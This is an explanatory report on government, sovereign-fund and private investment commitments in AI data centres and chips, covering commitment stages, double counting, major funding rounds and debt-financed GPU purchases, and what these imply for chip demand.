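# Sovereign and private capital commitments to AI infrastructure, and what they imply for chip demand

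## How investment money reaches chipmakers

Investment in AI infrastructure pays for the data centres, servers, chips and power equipment used to train and run AI models. Since 2025, governments, state-owned funds, private investors and technology companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of this investment. Chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), so a large share of the money should end up with the companies that design and make them. The size of that share and how soon chipmakers receive it depend on the kind of announcement.

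In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026), the American company that leads the AI chip market, announced financing platforms with six investment firms that aim to raise over $500 billion. It gave no timetable and no figure for any individual firm. In November, NVIDIA reported sales of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Those sales are of products that customers have received and must pay for, while the $500 billion is money that investors may provide for projects they have yet to assess.

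### From investor to chip factory

An investor can put money into a fund, whose manager chooses what to buy, or buy shares directly from an AI company. Fund investors usually promise an amount and pay it in portions when the manager asks, and payment for a large share purchase may also be spread over several years. By late July 2026, NVIDIA had promised to buy $25 billion of shares in AI companies. It expected to pay $18 billion before its financial year ended in January 2027 and the rest over the following three years, "subject to certain contingencies", according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

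The AI company spends part of the money on computing. Several of the largest AI labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, do not own big data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues name OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) as examples. These labs rent from cloud providers, either by the GPU-hour (one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip) or under a negotiated contract with a minimum annual spend. Under both arrangements, they pay most of the money over a period of years, as they use the machines.

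The cloud provider has to spend much earlier. Someone must buy the land, arrange the power supply and put up the building before any server can run, and NVIDIA's founder Jensen Huang described these as "often two to three years out", the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported. On that timing, an empty site funded in 2026 would have working chips in 2028 or 2029. Often a separate data-centre developer builds and owns the site, then leases it to the cloud provider for fifteen or twenty years.

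Smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, depend on borrowed money, and lenders want them to have a customer first. Arnold, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, estimates in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026) that the largest cloud companies signed contracts worth more than $100 billion to rent computing from neoclouds in the six months to March 2026. Most of the contracts ran for five years. Arnold judges them critical to the neoclouds' ability to raise project finance, so a rental commitment can lead to a chip order without new investment in an AI company. The contracts are much shorter than the life of the assets, so the neocloud bears the risk that customers won't renew.

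Server makers come next in the chain. Firms such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro buy chips already mounted on boards, add networking, power and cooling parts, and sell complete servers and racks. Others, such as Quanta and Foxconn, build to a customer's own design. The chip designer (NVIDIA, AMD or Broadcom) records its revenue at this stage, although it can be paid later. NVIDIA's customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July 2026, equal to 60 days of sales, up from 45 days three months earlier. The company attributed the rise to longer payment terms on large agreements with certain customers with good credit.

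Most chip designers own no factories. They pay manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea to make their chips, and they buy memory from Samsung, Micron and others. Only a fraction of the original investment reaches these suppliers. In the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA's cost of revenue, which covers manufacture, was $24.1 billion, about 25% of its $96.2 billion in sales. Much of the investment also leaves the country that announced it. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the American boom in AI spending added less to the country's GDP than the headline figures suggest, because so much of the hardware is imported.

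Chipmakers order parts well before their customers pay them. By 26 July 2026 NVIDIA had promised its suppliers $279 billion to secure parts for servers that its customers have yet to pay for. Of that, $175 billion falls in its 2028 and 2029 financial years. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put NVIDIA's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. If enough data-centre projects failed, NVIDIA would still have to take the parts or renegotiate the orders.

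### How firm a commitment is

"Commitment" means any publicly stated intention to spend or invest a sum, whether or not it is legally binding. The table lists the usual stages, from loosest to firmest. Contract terms vary, and most are private.

| Stage | What exists | Who can still withdraw, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A sum in a speech or press release | Whoever made it, at the cost of reputation or political favour |
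| Memorandum of understanding or letter of intent | A signed plan, usually not binding on the sum | Either party, at the cost of fees and time already spent |
| Binding agreement | A contract, often with conditions such as permits, finance or a finished building | Either party, usually free of charge, if a condition fails; otherwise damages or a termination fee |
| Committed capital | Investors' contractual promise to supply money to a fund | The fund manager, who may never ask for it; an investor who refuses a request can lose part of its existing stake |
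| Drawdown | Cash in the fund's account | Rarely the investor; the manager can still choose what to buy, or return the money |
| Purchase order | An order for a stated quantity of chips or servers | The buyer, on the contract's terms, which range from no charge to the loss of a deposit |
| Delivery | Hardware at the buyer's premises, and a bill | Nobody, unless the goods are faulty; a buyer who does not pay is in default |
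| Chips powered and in use | Working computing capacity | The purchase is final, but a tenant can leave when its contract ends and the owner bears the loss |

NVIDIA's $500 billion platforms were at the second of these stages when the company announced them. They rested on memorandums of understanding, and the partnerships remained "subject to execution of the final agreements". Signing those agreements would not release the whole sum. NVIDIA said the financial firms would judge each project on its customer, its cash flow and the likely resale value of its equipment, so each project has to pass through the later stages separately.

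A signed contract can also take years to lead to any payment, or never lead to one. In August 2026 NVIDIA agreed to guarantee obligations of up to $105 billion at a planned data-centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will be the tenant. The guarantees take effect in phases as conditions are met, such as a building becoming ready for service. NVIDIA expects the first phase in its 2029 financial year, which begins early in 2028. NVIDIA is already bound by the agreement, but it may never have to pay anything if OpenAI pays its rent.

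Projects do not always go through every stage, or go through them in order. A cloud company that fears a shortage can order chips before its lenders have signed, and a company that pays from its own profits needs no fund, committed capital or drawdown. Delivered chips can sit in a warehouse while the building waits for electricity. A government can also stop a shipment late in the process by refusing an export licence, which matters most for state funds that want chips in their own countries.

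### Three pools of money

The largest pool of money is spending by the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, and by extension Meta and Oracle). They report it as capital expenditure, or capex, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as servers, chips, buildings and power equipment. Arnold put the capex of the 14 largest publicly owned data-centre operators at close to $750 billion for 2026, against a little under $450 billion in 2025. These companies buy hardware directly and can order it within months of deciding to. Their capex is still a loose guide to chip purchases, because it also pays for buildings, ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, and because managers can cut the spending planned for a year.

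Private investors buy shares or make loans. In a mega-round, one company raises billions of dollars at once by selling shares privately. Private credit is lending by investment firms rather than banks, and it increasingly uses the chips themselves as collateral. NVIDIA's six partners plan to use computing hardware as collateral for new debt, Gillespie (2026) reported. Such loans are tied more closely to chip purchases than share sales are, because they usually pay for specific equipment.

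State money comes from governments and from state-owned investment funds, known as sovereign wealth funds, such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. It can take many forms, including shares in an AI lab, a stake in a data-centre developer, a subsidy, and a direct purchase of chips for a national computing centre.

Adding the three pools together would count some of the money more than once. Suppose a sovereign wealth fund buys $5 billion of shares in an AI lab, the lab signs a $5 billion contract with a cloud provider, and the provider spends $5 billion on a data centre to fulfil it. The three announcements total $15 billion, but the data centre cost $5 billion. Debt can also make state money hard to distinguish from private money. According to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026), much of the $500 billion is likely to come through securities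 backed by GPUs. These would spread the exposure across insurers, pension systems and sovereign wealth funds, so some of what looks like private credit could be state money. Chipmakers are also investors. NVIDIA spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025, according to its quarterly filing (NVIDIA, 2026). If a company uses such money to buy NVIDIA's chips, the arrangement is called circular financing.

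Even without double counting, only part of the money invested in AI companies is spent on chips. Carpinelli and colleagues list recruiting and keeping staff as one of AI labs' two largest costs, alongside computing. In some share sales, the money goes to existing shareholders and the company gets nothing. Computing budgets mostly pay for renting chips, which may have been bought years ago. NVIDIA gives a March 2026 price of about $2.35 per GPU-hour for a one-year rental of its H100, a chip that dates from 2022. At that price, $1 billion rents roughly 48,600 H100s for a year, and if those chips are already installed, the payment leads to no new order. The rent also covers electricity, the building and the cloud provider's profit.

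An investment can also lead to chip orders larger than the investment itself. A lab that has raised money can sign a long contract with a cloud provider, which can borrow against that contract to buy several years' worth of hardware upfront. The size of a funding round therefore doesn't set a minimum or maximum for the chip purchases that follow.

### Gigawatts, accelerators and H100-equivalents

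An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, with thousands of small processing units that work in parallel. This design suits matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training and running a model. NVIDIA's GPUs are the best-known accelerators. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with Broadcom, so Google's spending on TPUs adds to demand for chips without adding to NVIDIA's sales.

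Accelerators differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is a poor measure of their total computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. If a chip performs 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, 100,000 of those chips count as 250,000 H100-equivalents. The result depends on which operations the analyst chooses, because newer chips gain more on low-precision than on high-precision arithmetic. It also usually leaves out differences in memory and networking that can matter as much in practice.

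Companies that build data centres more often state a site's size in gigawatts (billions of watts) of capacity, the most power it can draw at one time. Facility power includes cooling and electrical losses, while IT power counts only the computers. If cooling and losses add a quarter to what the computers use, a site with one gigawatt of facility power has 800 megawatts for its computers. Companies often announce capacity without saying which measure they are using. Arnold counted 23.1 gigawatts of IT capacity under construction at 831 sites worldwide at the end of September 2025. With the same allowance for cooling and losses, that would be nearly 29 gigawatts of facility power.

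Power suits long-term planning because a site's supply lasts for decades, longer than its chips. NVIDIA estimates that the 4.25 gigawatts it is backing in Ohio could support about 1.5 million of its GPUs, worth $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, with each generation of hardware. The leases run for 20 years, long enough to replace the chips several times. A gigawatt announced today may therefore lead to one sale of chips or several, because nobody has yet decided on the later purchases.

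### Where the evidence comes from

Each stage between a pledge and a working chip leaves different records. Governments and funds publish their pledges, and investors and companies announce share sales and loans. Buyers' accounts show capex and signed contracts, while chip suppliers' accounts show deliveries, unpaid bills and commitments to their own suppliers. Satellite images, building permits and power data can show whether a site exists and has electricity. Analysts can use prices and power figures to link these records, for instance by converting a sum in dollars to a number of chips. The histories of individual deals, and of pledges made before the AI boom, give some idea of the realisation rate, which is the share of an announced sum that is spent within the stated period.

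## What governments and state funds have pledged

Governments pay for AI infrastructure from their own budgets and through sovereign wealth funds. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026*, published in July 2026, counted 109 active funds with combined assets of $15.1 trillion. State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to Global SWF figures reported in The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the funds' assets, and not all of it went to AI. The 14 largest publicly owned data-centre operators spent more than six times as much on capex in 2025.

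### How a state fund invests

A government usually starts a fund with money it does not need to spend immediately. Oil and gas supplied most of that money in Norway and the Gulf. Temasek, one of Singapore's two big funds, grew out of the state's shareholdings in local companies, which still made up 41% of its portfolio in March 2025. Funds in the European Union draw on budget surpluses, postal savings and EU recovery money, among other sources. Later, a fund can also use dividends and interest, sell assets, borrow, or manage money for outside investors. Some funds must also pay their governments, as Mubadala does through dividends to Abu Dhabi.

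Assets under management are the current value of everything a fund owns. Most of that value is already tied up in shares, property and whole companies, so a fund has to sell something before it can spend that money on AI. Mubadala reported $385 billion under management in its 2025 results, but it invested $39 billion that year, nearly all of it matched by $38 billion of proceeds from earlier investments. Growth in assets also doesn't mean that governments have paid in more. The world's funds gained almost $2 trillion in eighteen months, and IE University attributes about half of that to growth in existing portfolios and the rest to newly listed funds and changes of method.

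Funds often co-invest, putting money directly into a deal alongside a private equity firm, a technology company or another state's fund. They can also give money to an outside manager, as Mubadala's indirect investment arm did with $19 billion in 2025. Companies usually publish the size of the whole deal but not each investor's share, which makes it easy to overstate what a state has paid. When Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) joined the $55 billion purchase of the video-game company Electronic Arts, its own share was reportedly about $20 billion.

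IE University's figures have the same limitation, because they include the full value of each deal rather than only what the sovereign funds paid. Its researchers recorded deals worth $404 billion between July 2024 and December 2025, counting each deal once. Their ranking of individual funds credits every participant with the full value, so the amounts in the ranking add up to about $496 billion. A deal's value equals the state's money only when one sovereign fund was the sole buyer.

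Sovereign funds rarely invest for financial return alone. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company. IE University recorded 20 deals for PIF, 11 of them for projects or joint ventures in Saudi Arabia. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* describes a growing domestic role for funds across the region. Javier Capapé, the survey's editor, told Reuters that governments use the funds "more and more" to carry out national strategies (George, *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds*). A fund with such a mandate may pay for a data centre at home that a purely commercial investor would build somewhere cheaper.

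Norway's $2.1 trillion fund, the largest, is the clearest contrast because it invests mainly in already listed shares, which brings the companies no new money. Its biggest direct purchase in IE University's records was a $6.11 billion stake in a German electricity grid. None of the AI deals the survey names involves Norway.

### The main commitments

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in building an AI fund. Mubadala and G42, a local technology group, founded MGX in 2024. On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that its first fund had raised $49 billion against a target of $45 billion and had invested in 14 companies (The National, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, 2026). The investors included other sovereign funds from the region and pension funds from around the world. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that the emirate had not relied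 on outsiders in this way before. It is unclear how much of the total is Abu Dhabi's own money.

*Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) describes the fund's $49 billion as committed capital. Part of it will never pay for computing. MGX has backed OpenAI and the data-centre operators Khazna and Vantage, but also TikTok and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

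Several other large figures published for MGX measure different things. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) gives a target of more than $100 billion in assets under management. IE University's ranking lists MGX at $50 billion, which a footnote describes as a target that includes debt and outsiders' money. The same survey credits MGX with $41.5 billion of "identifiable commitments", but that is the combined size of deals in which MGX was often one of many buyers.

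The Kuwait Investment Authority is a founding investor in Helix Digital Infrastructure, which the American investment firm KKR launched with over $10 billion of committed capital. The other founders are KKR itself, NVIDIA and the American power producer Vistra. Adam Selipsky, who used to run Amazon's cloud business, leads the company. Helix plans to build data centres together with their power supply and network connections, because a delay in any one of them can hold up a site. It is open to further institutional investors, according to Fierce Network's *PE firm KKR launches Helix to coordinate AI infrastructure projects*. The $10 billion covers all four founders, so it gives only an upper limit for Kuwait's initial share. NVIDIA's part may turn out to be circular financing, since NVIDIA is also Helix's technology partner.

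Joint ventures account for the largest sums from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. In December 2025 the Qatar Investment Authority and Brookfield, a Canadian investment manager, announced a $20 billion equal partnership to develop data-centre campuses. IE University attributes the full $20 billion to one fund, although an equal partner would be responsible for half. Saudi Arabia's PIF launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, with partnerships of about $10 billion each with Google Cloud and the chipmaker AMD. Singapore's other big fund, GIC, joined a $15 billion venture with the data-centre operator Equinix in October 2024.

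The European Union, Japan and South Korea rely more on public budgets. In November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, the news agency Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). When the Commission announced the programme in February 2025, it planned four sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

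Japan has no active sovereign wealth fund, but its government announced in November 2024 that it would provide more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion at the time) in public support for chips and AI by the 2030 financial year. South Korea has a sovereign wealth fund with $232 billion in assets, but its main AI programme is the separate ₩150 trillion (roughly $100 billion) National Growth Fund. The government launched this programme in December 2025, and it combines state-guaranteed bonds with private money. Both countries' programmes also subsidise chip factories, and that spending should not be counted as demand for chips because it increases their supply.

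| Date | State investor | Sum | Stage | Purpose | Known to be spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Singapore (GIC) | $15 billion, with partners | Joint venture | Data centres in the US | Unknown |
| November 2024 | Japan | Over ¥10 trillion by the 2030 financial year | Public pledge, subject to budgets | Chip industry and AI | Unknown |
| January 2025 | Abu Dhabi (MGX) | $7 billion | Initial commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme | Data centres in the US | Unknown |
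| May 2025 | Saudi Arabia (PIF, through Humain) | About $10 billion with Google Cloud and $10 billion with AMD | Partnerships, terms private | Data centres and chips | Unknown |
| June 2025 | Kuwait, later also Singapore (Temasek) | Undisclosed shares of a partnership seeking $30 billion, or $100 billion with debt | Anchor investors in the partnership | Data centres and power | One purchase valued at about $40 billion, shared with other buyers |
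| December 2025 | Qatar | $20 billion, half each with Brookfield | Joint venture | Data centres | Unknown |
| December 2025 | South Korea | ₩150 trillion, including private money | Public programme | AI, chips, batteries and other industries | Unknown |
| June 2026 | Kuwait | Part of over $10 billion | Committed capital in Helix | Data centres, power and networks | Unknown |
| July 2026 | Abu Dhabi (MGX) and outside investors | $49 billion | Committed capital | Shares in AI companies, chips, data centres | 14 companies backed, total unknown |
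| November 2026 | European Union | About €30 billion | Public pledge | Seven computing centres | Unknown |
| None | Norway | No AI pledge | None | Mainly listed shares | Not applicable |

The last column is mostly empty because funds rarely publish how much they have paid into a particular project. Mubadala, for instance, stopped disclosing its annual revenue and net income in 2021, and it reports investment as one total for all industries. Adding up the rows would be misleading because they mix state money, private money and debt, cover different periods, and in some cases overlap.

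### How one purchase ends up in several totals

Kuwait's June 2025 commitment shows how pledges overlap. BlackRock, its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners, MGX and Microsoft had set up the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) in September 2024, aiming to raise $30 billion of equity and up to $100 billion including loans (BlackRock, 2025). Kuwait became the first financial anchor investor from outside the founding group. A list of AI commitments at that point would have included AIP's $100 billion target, or $30 billion if it covered only equity.

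In October 2025, AIP, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, in a deal worth about $40 billion. They completed the purchase on 21 July 2026 (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). RTTNews reported that it was AIP's first investment and counted towards its $30 billion target. Adding Aligned's $40 billion to AIP's $100 billion therefore counts AIP's share of the purchase twice.

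The Aligned purchase appears in more than one investor's record. MGX is a founder of AIP and also a buyer in its own name. Mubadala, which gave MGX more capital in 2025, lists the purchase among the highlights of its annual results. Kuwait's sovereign fund is an anchor investor in AIP, and the fund's infrastructure arm, Wren House, hired Milbank to advise it on the deal (Milbank, 2026). A researcher collecting announcements by country could easily record the purchase three times, under Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and the United States.

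Even the $40 billion is a poor guide to new construction. It is Aligned's enterprise value, which includes the company's debts, so the buyers probably paid less than that in cash. That cash went to the previous owners, funds run by Macquarie Asset Management, and did not buy any chips. Aligned has 50 campuses and more than five gigawatts of operating and planned capacity. Its new owners may pay to finish the planned part, but that would be on top of the purchase price.

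### Where the money is heading, and when

Pledges are useful mainly as a guide to what governments want. IE University identified 30 deals in AI and computing between July 2024 and December 2025, worth $118.5 billion in total. About $56 billion was for rounds in AI labs and similar companies, $43 billion for data centres, $10 billion for Humain and $7 billion for Stargate. Only $2.5 billion was for chip and hardware start-ups. The split is approximate, since the seven deals named in the first group add up to about $48 billion, not $56 billion. Even so, state funds mostly invest in companies that use or house computing and leave chip design to others.

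American companies and projects accounted for 55% of the value of all sovereign deals in the survey, up from 31% in the previous eighteen months. This matters to chipmakers because chips for a data centre in Texas need no American export licence, so a Gulf fund's investment there is likely to meet fewer obstacles than one in the Gulf.

Hardly any of these commitments specifies a number of chips, a model or a delivery date, though some come close. Anthropic intends to use its $65 billion funding round of May 2026, in which MGX took part, to expand its computing capacity, according to Fortune (2026), but it can rent that capacity from providers that already own the chips. Other pledges are in gigawatts. MGX, France's state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and NVIDIA are planning a campus near Paris that was to reach 1.4 gigawatts. In June 2026 they said the programme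 might eventually provide 3 gigawatts across France. Suppliers can infer from the new figure that the partners are keen, but not what to manufacture next year.

Dates in a tally can also mislead. IE University's value for the fourth quarter of 2025 was $160 billion, nearly six times that of the second quarter, mainly because of a few very large transactions within six weeks, the biggest of which was Electronic Arts. The survey lists its deals as closed, but it includes Mubadala's purchase of the advertising company Clear Channel Outdoor, which closed in February 2026, two months after the survey period ended. The Aligned deal took nine months to go from agreement to completion. Payments may therefore come most of a year after a jump in announced deals, and construction adds further delay when the money is for a new site.

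### Oil income and the Iran war

Gulf funds back more of the commitments in the table than any other group, so their ability to pay is important. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran forced the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil, according to Invest with Abu Dhabi's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war*. The closure raised oil prices but reduced how much Gulf producers could ship. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from about $73 a barrel before the war to about $95 in late November. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines to ports outside the strait, but Qatar and Kuwait do not, so they benefit less from the higher price.

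Gulf funds kept investing despite the Iran war. The five biggest spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster rate than over the previous five years (Semafor, *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war*, 2026). Investment in the first half of 2026 reached a record $53.9 billion, almost half of it in the United States (Semafor, *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year*, 2026). In October, Global SWF forecast $136 billion for the full year, which would be the second-highest annual total ever (Martin, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*, 2026). Reaching that would take about $82 billion in the second half. These figures all come from Global SWF and cover every industry, not just AI.

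The funds' size explains much of this resilience. The largest funds of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE hold about $5 trillion, Semafor reported, so even $136 billion is less than 3% of their assets. A fund can also keep investing for some time without new oil money by selling other holdings, as Mubadala's 2025 figures suggest. MGX's turn to outside investors began before the war. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Weighs Raising Billions for AI Investment Fund* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the company was considering raising up to $25 billion from them.

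Global SWF found that Qatar's fund had been investing about $2 billion less per quarter since the start of March, and that no other Gulf fund had slowed down. Kuwait depends on the strait as much as Qatar does, but it became a founding investor in Helix, a venture that The Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported on in June, more than three months into the war.

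Spending in 2026 is weaker evidence about later years, because funds may have agreed some of those deals before the war began. Semafor described the funds' future strategy as "far murkier" than their first-quarter totals. In *The Gulf’s Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*, Rebecca Patterson and Ishaan Thakker of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that by December the war was in its tenth month and draining Gulf budgets. Gulf money was still paying for American AI projects, they wrote, though on tighter terms, and China was offering the Gulf cheaper alternatives. Economists' forecasts of a Gulf recovery in 2027 assume the war is resolved in some way by then. If it goes on, governments could ask their funds for more money at home. Joint ventures that have yet to spend most of their budgets, such as Qatar's with Brookfield, would be easier to slow down than funds that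 have already collected binding promises.

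## Private funding rounds and financing arranged by chipmakers

Share sales by AI labs made up the largest group of sovereign AI deals in IE University's survey, but state funds usually buy only part of each one. Private investors and the labs' chip and cloud suppliers buy much of the rest. The suppliers often announce a purchase contract alongside their investment. A round with such a contract is better evidence of future chip orders than an ordinary share sale, but it makes it harder to tell how much the lab would have bought without the supplier's help.

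### The largest rounds

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised the largest rounds. Elon Musk founded xAI, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. The table gives the headline sums.

| Announced | Company | Headline sum | Main investors | Known conditions | Linked purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | SoftBank | Part depended on OpenAI changing its corporate structure by the end of the year | Part intended for Stargate |
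| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed | None announced | None specified |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | NVIDIA, Microsoft | Both sums are maximums | $30 billion of Microsoft cloud computing |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Valor, Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign fund, MGX, NVIDIA | None announced | More data centres and GPUs |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | Singapore's GIC, Coatue | Includes part of the November money | None specified |
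| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Amazon, NVIDIA, SoftBank | $35 billion of Amazon's share is conditional | $100 billion of Amazon cloud computing and five gigawatts of NVIDIA systems |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to $25 billion from Amazon and $40 billion from Google | Amazon, Google | $50 billion depends on later milestones | Over $100 billion of Amazon cloud computing in ten years |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Several, including MGX | May include some of the April money | More computing capacity |
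| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15 billion so far | UAE investors and Coatue expected to lead | Round may still be open | Talks on computing capacity in the UAE |

The largest private round, OpenAI's in March 2026, valued the company at $852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and NVIDIA and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each, together about 90% of the money. OpenAI described the total as committed capital, so it did not receive all of it at once. Amazon planned to pay $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions, which reportedly included a stock-market listing. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until at least 2027 to concentrate on AI safety, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资* (2026). If the listing condition still applies, Amazon's second payment may also be delayed.

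SoftBank split its $30 billion into three instalments, the last due in October 2026. It also took out a $40 billion bridge loan, mainly to pay for its OpenAI shares, and expected to replace this short-term loan with other funding. Investors can therefore use debt to fund equity investments in labs.

The purchases tied to these investments affect chipmakers differently. OpenAI agreed to spend an extra $100 billion with Amazon over eight years, twice what Amazon was investing, and to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI accelerator. Much of that money will not go to NVIDIA. OpenAI also planned to use five gigawatts of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems for training and running models.

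NVIDIA's $30 billion investment in OpenAI replaced a 2025 letter of intent under which it might have invested up to $100 billion, with $10 billion on signing and the rest as OpenAI put each gigawatt into service, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped*. Most of the money in the original plan depended on OpenAI installing chips. Buying ordinary shares gives NVIDIA less control over how OpenAI spends the money, but lets OpenAI spend it sooner. NVIDIA spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July 2026, enough to cover the whole purchase.

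Anthropic has similar deals with its suppliers. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, and Google agreed to $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion later. More than three-quarters of the combined $65 billion depended on future events. A separate $65 billion round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). If that round included the $15 billion of immediate investment from April, it raised $50 billion in new money.

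Even careful sources can overstate how much a chipmaker has invested. Fortune (2025), citing the data company PitchBook, reported that NVIDIA had invested $6.6 billion in OpenAI in October 2025 and $6 billion in xAI in November. Both figures match the totals of whole rounds, in which NVIDIA was at most one of several investors. In OpenAI's $6.6 billion sale that October, current and former employees sold their own shares, so the proceeds went to them and could not pay for computing.

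### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

The reported size of OpenAI's most recent funding round shrank quickly. Investors approached the company in September 2026, and by early October it was seeking at least $30 billion. OpenAI set its own valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money and had no lead investor, 金融界 reported. Usually a lead investor negotiates the valuation and others invest on the same terms. Several UAE funds, including MGX, were discussing a joint investment of up to $10 billion, and BlackRock was also in talks.

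By 23 October, OpenAI's valuation in the round had fallen to $1.25 trillion and the amount to be raised had changed to "up to" $30 billion, with UAE investors and the American investment firm Coatue in the lead. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reports that people familiar with the deal described it as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock-market listing. OpenAI hoped to have the deal signed by the end of the following week.

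On 31 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) reported that OpenAI had secured $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought for the first close, when a company accepts the first investors' money while others can still join. OpenAI was also considering an offer to wealthy individuals. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. That is half of what it wanted in early October, although later investors could still add to it. The UAE's share is unknown.

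At the same time, OpenAI was negotiating a commercial agreement for more computing capacity from the UAE, ifeng.com reported. If that agreement and the Emirati investment in OpenAI both go through, Emirati companies would receive payments from a lab that Emirati investors helped to fund. Chips installed in the UAE would need American export licences.

The $15 billion is small next to OpenAI's plans. In February 2026 the company told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, or $120 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. At that rate, the new money would last between six and seven weeks, and the full $122 billion from March would last about a year. Share sales can fund the early part of such a plan, but most of the money has to come from customers or lenders.

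### How debt turns a little equity into a large purchase

A lab that lacks the cash to buy chips can rent them from a company that borrows to buy them. Investors often set up a company only for this, called a special-purpose vehicle. They provide some of the money as equity, and lenders provide the rest. The vehicle buys the chips, leases them to the lab, and uses the rent to repay the lenders. If the lab stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell them or rent them to someone else.

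For a January 2026 lease to xAI, Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by the American investment firm Valor, bought $5.4 billion of NVIDIA chips and related equipment. Apollo, another American investment firm, led $3.5 billion of financing. If the rest was equity, investors put in $1.9 billion and each dollar of equity bought $2.84 of equipment. NVIDIA was an anchor investor in the fund, so it helped pay for its own chips.

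If investors put in equity *E* and lenders cover a share *L* of the cost, the vehicle can buy equipment worth *E* ÷ (1 − *L*). If lenders cover 65% of the cost, $1 billion of equity buys almost $2.9 billion of hardware, and if they cover 80%, it buys $5 billion.

xAI still has to earn enough to pay the rent. If the $3.5 billion were a loan at 9% a year, repaid in equal monthly amounts over five years, the vehicle would owe its lenders about $870 million a year (the actual terms may differ). xAI's rent would have to cover that and a return for the equity investors. After three years, $1.6 billion of the loan would be outstanding. If xAI failed then, the lenders would recover everything only if the used equipment was worth at least 29% of its original price.

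Chip values are therefore central to this type of loan. In *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class*, NVIDIA argues that chips hold their value. It points out that customers still rent the A100, a chip from 2020, and that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The median price of H100s rented on demand rose from about $2.00 to $2.70 between October 2025 and June 2026. But NVIDIA benefits if lenders believe this argument, and H100s rented for far more in 2023 than in October 2025. Prices during a shortage are also a poor guide to what a lender could get after a large lab failed, when many machines might come onto the market at once.

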